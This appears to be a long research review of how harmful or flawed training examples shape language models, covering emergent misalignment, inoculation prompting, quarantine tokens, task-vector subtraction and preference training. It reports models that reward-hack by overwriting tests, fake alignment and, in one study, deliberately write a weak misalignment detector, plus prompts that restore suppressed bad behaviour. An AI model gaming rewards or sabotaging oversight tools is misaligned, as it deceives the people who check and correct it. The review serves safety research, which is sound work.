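Some examples in a harmful dataset contribute more than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Another model judged its answers to 44 questions, rating more than 95% of them aligned before the training and more than 40% misaligned afterwards.

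To estimate an example's influence, the researchers calculated how the model's parameters would have to change to make that example more probable, and compared this with the change that would make harmful answers to the test questions more probable. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the greater the estimated influence. A more elaborate version that accounts for the curvature of the loss gave slightly better results.

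Paulo and colleagues checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining the model, with 12 runs for each selection. The model trained on all the wrong career advice had a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on only 5% of the examples (about 295) produced a rate of up to 60% with one selection and 20% with another.

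The low-influence examples were therefore still harmful. They seem to have diluted the stronger examples when the model trained on both, which is why removing them made the model worse. Part of the difference also came from how well the model learned to give bad advice. It gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

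An example's influence is hard to judge by reading it. Advice that was overconfident or clearly wrong tended to have more influence, but choosing examples by these traits changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by estimated influence. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate. Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which doesn't fully agree with the result about clear errors. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

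The most influential examples also differ between models. For career and education advice, two models' influence estimates were sometimes negatively correlated, so the examples that mattered most to one model could matter least to the other. Estimates from repeated training of the same model had correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. Removing the worst examples for one model may therefore help another model much less.

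### Describing bad behaviour without demonstrating it

A text can discuss bad behaviour without giving the model an example to copy. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written by a language model from the same content did. The cause may be the question-and-answer format, which resembles the way people use the model, or the machine-written style.

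Descriptions can have a stronger effect when they are about the model itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, such as overwriting the tests that check a program. The researchers generated two sets of documents, one describing Claude as often hacking its rewards and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither contained demonstrations of hacking.

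In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents about a hacking Claude, and fell to 3.5% when the documents were about an honest Claude instead. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. But the documents about a hacking Claude did not increase hacking in one of the larger models, and those about an honest Claude did not reduce it in the smallest.

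After training on the documents about an honest Claude, the largest model hacked less often, but its private reasoning was about seeking reward in 2.2% of cases, up from 0.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents that described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

Realistic further training removed most of the damage. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or close to it, and deception rose slightly in only one case. Some smaller increases and decreases in reward hacking and flattery remained. The remaining effects were generally larger after reinforcement learning than after training on written examples, probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, which gives its existing habits more influence.

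### Documents about AI in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the earliest stage of training, in which a model learns from hundreds of billions of words of general text. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the material about AI. Two of the models received extra machine-written documents, about 1% of the training data, in which an AI in a difficult situation chose either the harmful or the safe action.

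The researchers then described situations and asked the models to choose between a safe and a harmful action. They had written the extra documents to match some of these questions and used the others to test generalisation. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before it was trained as an assistant.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
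|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over fully to the held-back questions, while the small effect of the documents about misbehaving AIs did not carry over. A model picking at random would choose the harmful action half the time, so a rate of 51% may reflect indifference more than a preference for harm.

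All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also ended up safer than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, bad examples may help prepare a model for training that opposes them, even if they do no good by themselves.

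The evidence is limited because the models are small, the questions offer only two options, and the cost of pretraining allowed only one model per data mix. The extra safe documents also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. In a separate test, they did not protect models against emergent misalignment, where later training on bad examples makes a model behave badly more broadly.

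In both sets of experiments, the models mostly moved towards the behaviour that the documents attributed to an AI. This differs from learning to avoid a bad example, because the documents that helped described good behaviour. But the safe documents in *Alignment Pretraining* also explained why the AI had rejected the harmful alternative, and many described it considering that alternative first. They therefore come closer than a "DO NOT USE" label to using bad behaviour as a lesson. We don't know how much the rejected alternative contributed, because the researchers didn't test versions of the documents without it.

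### What would be a fair test?

A fair test has to separate the effect of the bad examples from the effect of everything else in the training data. For the vulnerable code, one could train copies of the same model on four datasets:

- secure code alone
- secure code plus vulnerable code with a warning
- secure code plus vulnerable code with a recommendation
- secure code plus vulnerable code with a label that has nothing to do with quality.

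The bad examples have helped the model learn to avoid flaws only if the second dataset leads to fewer flaws than the first. If the second dataset does no better than the first but better than the third, the model has made some use of the warning but would have been safer without the bad examples. The fourth dataset is necessary because any unusual label may change how the model generalises. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a special mode in which an AI behaves differently, then on harmful advice in that mode. Documents about harmless differences, such as relating every question to baking, also reduced misalignment outside the mode, but less than documents about unsafe behaviour did.

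Trainers should put the warning in the user's message or exclude it from the loss, so that the model doesn't simply learn to write warnings. They should then count security flaws in answers that carry no warning. They should also count how many answers both work and are secure, because a model that can no longer write code would also produce no security flaws.

Such a test needs far more than 30 answers per condition. If the untrained model writes vulnerable code in 5 of 30 answers and a trained model in none, the difference would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16.7% to half that rate would require about 250 answers per condition. The test would also need several training runs, because results can vary between them.

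Asking the model whether vulnerable code is bad would not show whether it would avoid writing such code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used training documents to convince a model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief under adversarial questioning, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when it learned to hack. A model might likewise explain correctly why code is unsafe and still write it.

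The test should also include requests that resemble the training examples, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment on such requests that the standard questions missed. The warnings could cover one kind of flaw, such as database queries that let an attacker insert commands, while the test looks for another, such as passwords stored without protection, to see whether avoidance carries over. The second flaw corresponds to the unrecorded pit. Emergent misalignment shows that the harmful effects of bad examples can spread much further, from insecure code to opinions about humanity, but none of these experiments shows that a warning about one security flaw helps a model avoid another.

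## Language model experiments: telling the model why the bad behaviour occurs

The label "DO NOT USE" marks an example as bad without explaining why an assistant would write it. In the teaching examples, the reason was that a user needed flawed code for a class, and the model trained on them showed almost no misalignment on standard questions. Inoculation prompting generalizes this by keeping each bad answer in the training data but adding an instruction that asks for it. Trainers then leave the instruction out when the model is deployed.

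### An instruction that accounts for the answer

Anthropic presents the method as a way to control what a model learns from flawed data when better oversight would be difficult or expensive. For example, a dataset might contain a request for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, with one test: for 10, the function should return 2. The recorded answer is a function that always returns 2, which passes the test but is wrong for 15. The trainers then work as follows:

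1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, in this case code that works only on the given test.
2. Add the instruction to the request in every training example.
3. Fine-tune the model to predict the recorded answers, including the cheating.
4. Give the finished model ordinary requests without the instruction.

A model fine-tuned without the instruction learns to cheat on new problems, while a model fine-tuned with it is much more likely to write a function that works for every number.

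Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose the model gives the cheating answer a probability of 0.01 after the plain request and 0.95 after a request to cheat, and training continues until the probability reaches 0.99. The log-odds must then rise by 9.2 without the instruction but only by 1.7 with it. Training can also make any remaining change depend on the instruction, which is absent later.

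The instruction gives a reason for the bad behaviour, which the recordings of the walk into the lava did not. The trainers choose this reason instead of inferring it, and it doesn't have to be true, since nobody asked for the cheating in the original data. It doesn't have to be innocent either. The line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attributes the bad answers to malice, though it is malice the model was instructed to show.

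### What the instruction suppressed

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish examples included the line, the model reliably answered in French.

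They then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking on harmless tasks, and unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example almost eliminated the misalignment, which they measured with 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt reduced the share of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three smaller models with 6.9 billion parameters each.

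However, the models that Tan and colleagues inoculated still wrote highly insecure code when nobody asked for it, as did the models trained on the teaching examples. This may be because the line about malice described the broad misalignment and not the flaws in the code.

Trainers need to know what the bad behaviour is, but they don't always need to know which examples contain it. In a further test, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 secure answers with 6,000 insecure ones, which all followed requests containing a secret trigger phrase. They added the same line to every example, saying that the assistant was malicious only when a request contained an unusual token. This prevented most of the misalignment that the phrase would otherwise have caused, even though the line didn't specify the phrase or mark the bad examples.

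### Does the instruction really work as an explanation?

Some evidence suggests that the instruction has to account for the behaviour. In the insecure code experiments, a line that resembled a working instruction but didn't mention errors had no protective effect, and neither did a meaningless string. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with the line "You are Bob" in each example. This line limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it. A similar line about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

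Other results fit this explanation less well. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model made it name the owl as its favourite animal about 25% of the time, up from about 10%. A line about hating owls prevented this, although hatred of owls can't explain a preference for them. A line about loving birds did not prevent it. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself. The exact word also mattered for misalignment, where "You are malicious" worked much better than "You are evil".

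*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) offers an alternative explanation. If every training example includes the same prompt, a model may learn to show the new behaviour only when it sees that prompt. Even an arbitrary prompt can have this effect, and it can restrict wanted behaviour as well as unwanted behaviour. Varying the prompt's wording during training made more of the wanted behaviour appear without the prompt, but also more of the unwanted behaviour.

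A member of the Anthropic project gave another explanation in a forum discussion of the method. On this view, the instruction inclines the model to behave even worse than the examples, so training on them doesn't strengthen the bad character. Another participant found it implausible that developers could get a good model by putting a malicious prompt before every training example, good or bad. These explanations can each be partly right. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts asking for the bad trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, so the prompt's meaning matters, at least in that setting.

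### Reward hacking in production training

Inoculation had so far relied on fixed examples. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that used reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own bad examples. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. As they expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

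Ordinary safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming work. Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

The Anthropic researchers then changed the instructions the model saw during training. Prompts that permitted or encouraged reward hacking greatly reduced the other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against hacking increased it. One plausible reason is that a well-meaning assistant would rarely cheat after a clear prohibition, so rewarding it for cheating anyway also rewards disobedience. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the permissive framing reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. The model still hacked its rewards, but the framing changed what it learned from doing so.

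*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The model trained on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program early or hard-coding the expected outputs. In runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking almost all the time by the end, and its misalignment rose. When the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

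Another replication, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, was less clear. They found the highest average misalignment with a prompt that asked the model to hack, but agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* points out that the replication's open models hacked consistently but became misaligned only in some runs, so inoculation had little to prevent.

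*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The behaviour returns with the context

The main objection is that some prompts may still bring out the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the line about a malicious, evil assistant, then tried other system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation). Some harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Across the prompts they tried, up to 31% of the inoculated models' answers were misaligned.

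In one case, inoculated models behaved worse when the inoculation prompt was present than models trained without it. The training data contained 90 questions with individually harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples reduced the rate to at most 1% in seven of ten models. But when the line was present, successfully inoculated models gave that answer nearly 100% of the time.

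Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could also bring the persona back. If the models had treated the instruction purely as a reason for the behaviour, an instruction against the behaviour should not have had this effect. But the result depends on the wording of the inoculation line. When the line was instead about a well-known person from the 20th century, only very similar prompts restored the persona.

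Conditional misalignment is a practical problem because developers may not know which harmless prompts to test. Users can also type the instruction deliberately. Africa and Holmes show how much of the bad behaviour this can restore in Qwen3.6-27B after training on examples of code that passes only the given tests. In the table, "inoculated in English" means that the trainers also mixed in clean examples under other prompts.

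| Training | Hard-coded answers without a request to cheat | With a request to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Inoculated in English | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Inoculated with a new token | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The original model hard-coded 31.5% of its answers when asked to cheat. English inoculation nearly eliminated unrequested cheating, but the resulting model cheated on request more than twice as often as the original.

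Clean examples can narrow the set of prompts that restore the behaviour. In one test in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), answers scored 90.6 out of 100 for capital letters under the exact training instruction and 14.0 under other requests for capitals. But with harmful advice, unrelated prompts that shared the instruction's structure still caused more leakage than other kinds of unrelated prompt.

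### Why the production results may be better

Dubiński and colleagues looked for differences that could explain Anthropic's success. One is that Anthropic's models trained on their own answers, while most fine-tuning experiments use answers written by someone else. They tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer all other questions truthfully. Under the same instruction, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of open questions if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if they came from another model. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under the similar and opposite prompts the researchers tried.

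Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, it gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the instruction. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers, and 18.4% in a separate run on answers written without reasoning. The reasoning may help because it includes an innocent motive for each wrong answer, such as that the user wants one.

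Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking may be less closely associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona. Anthropic also tested its models without the training instruction, so the production result doesn't show how they would behave if the training context returned. In another version of the experiment, Anthropic rewrote the prompts of existing runs and then fine-tuned on them, but this did not prevent misalignment.

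### Training the model to ignore the instruction

If the instruction has become a trigger, developers can train the model to behave the same with and without it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied this idea, called consistency training, to three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They had already inoculated the models while fine-tuning them on harmful advice or insecure code. They then took these steps:

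1. Collect 200 answers from the inoculated model without the instruction.
2. In one version, discard the misaligned answers, which left about 126.
3. Put the instruction back into the prompts.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the collected answers anyway.

For advice about extreme sports, the inoculated models gave almost no misaligned answers without the instruction, but 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when it was included. Consistency training reduced that rate to near zero. The same amount of training on ordinary instructions only partly closed the gap, so the pairing with the old instruction mattered.

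The protection extended to different wordings. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect references to a character. After consistency training on the sports models, the paraphrases and indirect prompts produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. For medical and financial advice, the rate stayed below about 4% for every prompt except an open request for a malicious, evil assistant.

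These low rates are imprecise because each is based on only 40 answers per model. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would give none in about one in eight such tests. Developers also have to know what the trigger is to train against it. They know their own inoculation prompt, but they may not know about an accidental cue elsewhere in the data.

One of the controls also weakens the original explanation of inoculation. Some models trained with a neutral prompt that mentioned only the subject, such as sports advice, and not the harmful behaviour. They showed a similar gap between answers with and without the training prompt. This suggests that describing the harmful trait is not what produces the effect, although Gautam and colleagues take the result as evidence that it is. The result fits Riché and Warncke's account, in which a fixed prompt can confine what a model learns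 regardless of the prompt's meaning.

### A context reserved for bad behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues tried to tie bad behaviour to a context unlike ordinary prompts. They added a new symbol, the quarantine token, to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Before any chat training, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about this symbol, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents described AIs that behaved badly only in quarantine mode, for the sake of safety research. In one example, an AI in quarantine mode played down signs of a heart attack, and a researcher's note explained that it would normally have advised calling the emergency services.

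After general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 pieces of risky advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode. They put some versions of the advice in German, in capitals or in an elaborate style to see whether harmless features would still carry over. They then tested the model without the token. The table shows the average rates of harmful advice and of misalignment on six broader tests.

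| Model and test prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Quarantine documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved both rates under an ordinary prompt, and the model still picked up the writing styles. But the word "quarantine" in a prompt restored the harmful advice completely, even without the special token. "Sandbox" and "simulation" are more worrying because developers might use them in real prompts.

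Plain inoculation prompting was at least as good overall. It led to less harmful advice and about the same level of broader misalignment, and it didn't need the extra documents. The token did better in one reinforcement learning experiment, where misalignment stayed low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Inoculation prompting did better when the model was also rewarded for following formatting instructions. In the quarantined models, such instructions became a partial trigger for misalignment.

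The method was also hard to tune. Ten million tokens of quarantine documents had little effect, and 300 million worked best, but with 1.8 billion the rate of harmful advice rose again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the many examples of misbehaviour better than the condition attached to them, which would be the same weakness that limits a "DO NOT USE" label. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did not work at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

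Africa and Holmes use a new token differently. They first train only the token's internal values, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait, until the token works as a name for the trait. They then use it as the whole inoculation prompt and delete it before release, so users cannot type it. In the sports-advice test on Qwen, the English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time in the model inoculated in English and 0.1% of the time in the model inoculated with the token. The method failed on harassment and on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. An attacker with access to the model's weights could still recover part of the behaviour in two of the three models tested. This supports Africa and Holmes's conclusion that the token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

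### Inoculating bad examples or leaving them out

Inoculation makes bad examples less harmful, but that is not yet evidence that training on them makes a model safer than leaving them out. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the inoculated models did about as well as models that never learned to hack, but no better. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists preventing the hacking as one of the measures that worked in Anthropic's study. Clean data does better when a trigger is present. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on secure code stayed aligned under prompts that brought out misalignment in inoculated models.

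Developers may still have good reasons to keep flawed data. They may be unable to find all the bad examples, or the examples may also teach a useful skill. In Africa and Holmes's programming test, the model inoculated in English wrote correct code 65.4% of the time despite training on answers that cheated. Inoculation makes training on such data less harmful to the model's safety.

Suppressing a bad answer also doesn't teach the model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors. A good answer had to reject the claim and give the right number, and inoculated models rarely did both.

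The quarantine experiment allows the most direct comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues also tested their model before it saw the risky advice. At that point it gave harmful advice 0% of the time and had a rate of 2% on the broader tests. After they fine-tuned it on the advice in quarantine mode, those rates rose to 21% and 17%, even under an ordinary prompt.

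## Language model experiments: training a model away from bad examples

Inoculation and quarantine teach a model to produce bad answers and then try to confine them. Trainers can instead use the bad examples to make such answers less probable. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss. Training then maximizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a bad word. This quantity is 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million. It keeps growing without limit as p approaches zero, like the distance in avoidance learning.

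In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to train GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, away from toxic online comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0%, but the model lost its ability to predict English, and its perplexity on ordinary articles rose from 16.4 to more than 10 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words.

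### Subtracting the scores of a toxic model

An earlier method avoids this damage by leaving the model unchanged and correcting its choices as it writes. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic comments (the anti-expert) and another on non-toxic comments (the expert). For each possible next word, they add the expert's score to the original model's score and subtract the anti-expert's. The new probability is proportional to

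P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α,

where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities under the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the correction. The table shows an invented example for the sentence "My new neighbour is …", with α at 2, the value used against toxicity.

| Next word | Original | Expert | Anti-expert | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 50% | 60% | 30% | 86.5% |
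| loud | 30% | 30% | 30% | 13.0% |
| stupid | 20% | 10% | 40% | 0.5% |

The expert assigns "stupid" a quarter of the probability that the anti-expert does, so the word's weight falls by a factor of 16. Both models assign "loud" the same probability, so it becomes less likely only because "kind" gains so much.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts from the web, with 25 continuations each. Plain GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once for 52% of the prompts, and the corrected model did so for 12.8%. Perplexity, measured with a larger model, rose from 25 to 32, although human raters found the two equally fluent. The expert alone produced toxic text for 46.4% of the prompts, so the toxic comments seem to have contributed a lot to the improvement. About 650 comments were enough to reduce toxicity substantially.

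A version without the expert used the original model in its place. It wrote something toxic for 19.1% of the prompts, but perplexity rose to 52 and the text became more repetitive. One likely reason is that the anti-expert differs from the original model in more than toxicity. Suppose the word "thus" has a probability of 1% in the original model and 0.1% in both comment models. The expert would cancel out the anti-expert and leave the word's weight unchanged. If the original model replaces the expert, the weight rises by a factor of 100, because the method then steers away from online comments in general. Liu and colleagues limit such effects by first discarding words that have a very low probability in the original model.

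Leaving out the expert made a bigger difference when the aim was to turn negative text positive. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the full method produced positive continuations 36% of the time, while subtracting a negative model alone did so 4% of the time.

These tests used new prompts but the same kind of harm that the anti-expert had learned. The correction also applies only while the extra models are running, and reversing its sign would make the text more toxic.

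### Subtracting a change in the weights

Ilharco and colleagues made the correction permanent. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on toxic comments, measured how each of its weights had changed, and moved the original weights the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_bad − θ).

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.3 and λ is 1, the new value is 0.7. Unlike gradient ascent, this is a single step of limited size. The researchers chose λ using separate validation data.

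The fine-tuned copy wrote toxic text 57% of the time. Subtracting the changes made by fine-tuning from the original model reduced its rate of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the rate to 1.8%, with a perplexity of 17.2. With 1,000 outputs per model, the two methods produced about 8 and 18 toxic outputs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

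The subtracted change contains everything the copy learned from the bad data, including harmless knowledge and style. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues report in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) that plain subtraction lowers performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They compare the weight changes from several fine-tuned models, find the directions these changes share, and subtract only the part unique to the toxic model. This cut toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark by 47% while preserving general knowledge. The part that counts as unique depends on which other fine-tuned models are used for comparison.

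Other proposals change how developers find the direction to subtract. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) keeps only the largest weight changes from harmful fine-tuning. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) aims to avoid fine-tuning on bad examples by converting directions in a model's internal activity into weight changes.

Ilharco and Damirchi both tested language models for toxicity, so their results don't show whether subtracting toxic comments would also prevent dangerous advice.

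### When one bad answer replaces another

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one accepted and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the ratio of the accepted answer's probability to the rejected one's, measured against the same ratio in a frozen copy of the original model. The ratio can rise even when both probabilities fall.

Suppose a learner on the map with three exits takes the goal exit 40% of the time, the lava exit 40% and the pit exit 20%. The trainers accept the goal and reject the lava. If the probabilities change to 20%, 1% and 79%, the ratio of goal to lava rises from 1 to 20. This is a large improvement by DPO's measure, even though the learner now walks into the pit about four times out of five.

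Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of accepted answers. They produced it with just one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

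Their theory explains why training can make the opposite of the preferred answer more likely. As a simplified example, suppose a model places its answers on a scale of agreement, with "Yes" at 3, "No" at −3 and "Never" at −4. Training it to favour "No" over "Never" moves its internal state in the direction from −4 to −3, which is towards agreement. A move of 0.5 raises the score of "Yes" by 1.5 and lowers the scores of "No" by 1.5 and "Never" by 2. If the probabilities started at 5% for "Yes", 80% for "No" and 15% for "Never", they would become 53%, 42% and 5%. Real models represent words in many dimensions, but they have the same problem, because the difference between two very similar answers may point in a very different direction from either one.

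Training a model away from bad examples can undo its safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each generate two answers to unsafe requests, then used DPO to make them prefer refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the 15% of requests held out from training. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

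The proposed remedy is to remove pairs that the model represents too similarly. Let a be the sum of the model's internal representations over the accepted answer, and b the same sum over the rejected one. The similarity score is

a · b − a · a.

This score predicted displacement much better than counting how many characters differ between the answers. When Razin and colleagues corrected it for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding ordinary training on the accepted answers also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals dropped again beyond that.

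The held-out requests came from the same benchmark, so they don't test new kinds of harm. Razin and colleagues also trained the models only to refuse, without trying to keep them helpful.

### Learning from rejected answers alone

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, found that the accepted answers in preference datasets were often barely safer than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. They therefore discarded the accepted answers and kept only those that people had marked as bad.

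The model writes its own answers to replace the accepted ones, producing 11 for each request, partly under instructions to behave morally. Training then raises the average probability of these answers and lowers the probability of the answer that humans labelled as bad, both relative to the original model. Averaging reduces the effect of a harmful answer among the 11.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with about 14,000 training requests and 1,582 others from the same dataset. Separate models scored the answers for harm and helpfulness. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

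| Training | Harm (lower is better) | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6% |
| Gradient ascent on bad answers | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6% |
| Imitating the model's own answers | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.6% |
| *Negating Negatives* | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7% |

Imitating the model's own answers reduced harm much less than the full method did, and it also hurt general knowledge. The bad answers therefore added something that good examples alone did not, although the methods also differ in other ways.

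But bad answers alone weren't enough either. Training without the model's own answers for comparison gave a harm score of −0.91. When the model generated those answers without the special instructions, the score was 1.09, hardly better than with no training. The method needs no good answers from people, but the model must be able to behave well when asked. In a test on another model, adding better positive examples hardly changed harm but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78.

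### Disagreeing with descriptions of bad traits

A model can also practise rejecting bad behaviour without seeing a full example of it. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained models on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The correct reply was always "I do not agree with this statement". The bad statement was only in the prompt, so the models did not learn to write it, unlike the bad code in the warned examples.

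At each training step, an algorithm searches for a small disturbance to the model's internal activity that would make it agree with a statement, and training then adjusts the model to disagree despite the disturbance. None of the statements mentions crime, weapons or any other dangerous request.

After 30 training steps, Qwen3-8B, an open model, almost never complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, even when they came with any of five kinds of jailbreak (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, though they began to fall if training continued. This is the clearest case so far of a model learning to avoid harms that were absent from its training data.

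The model became more reluctant to answer in general, refusing 66% of harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, up from 53%. A comparison model, trained in the same way but on 4,947 harmful requests, refused 99% of these harmless requests. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that general reluctance can't explain the whole improvement. The results were weaker on Mistral-7B, which started with less safety training. After eight steps with no settings adjusted, its compliance with direct harmful requests fell from 79% to 33%.

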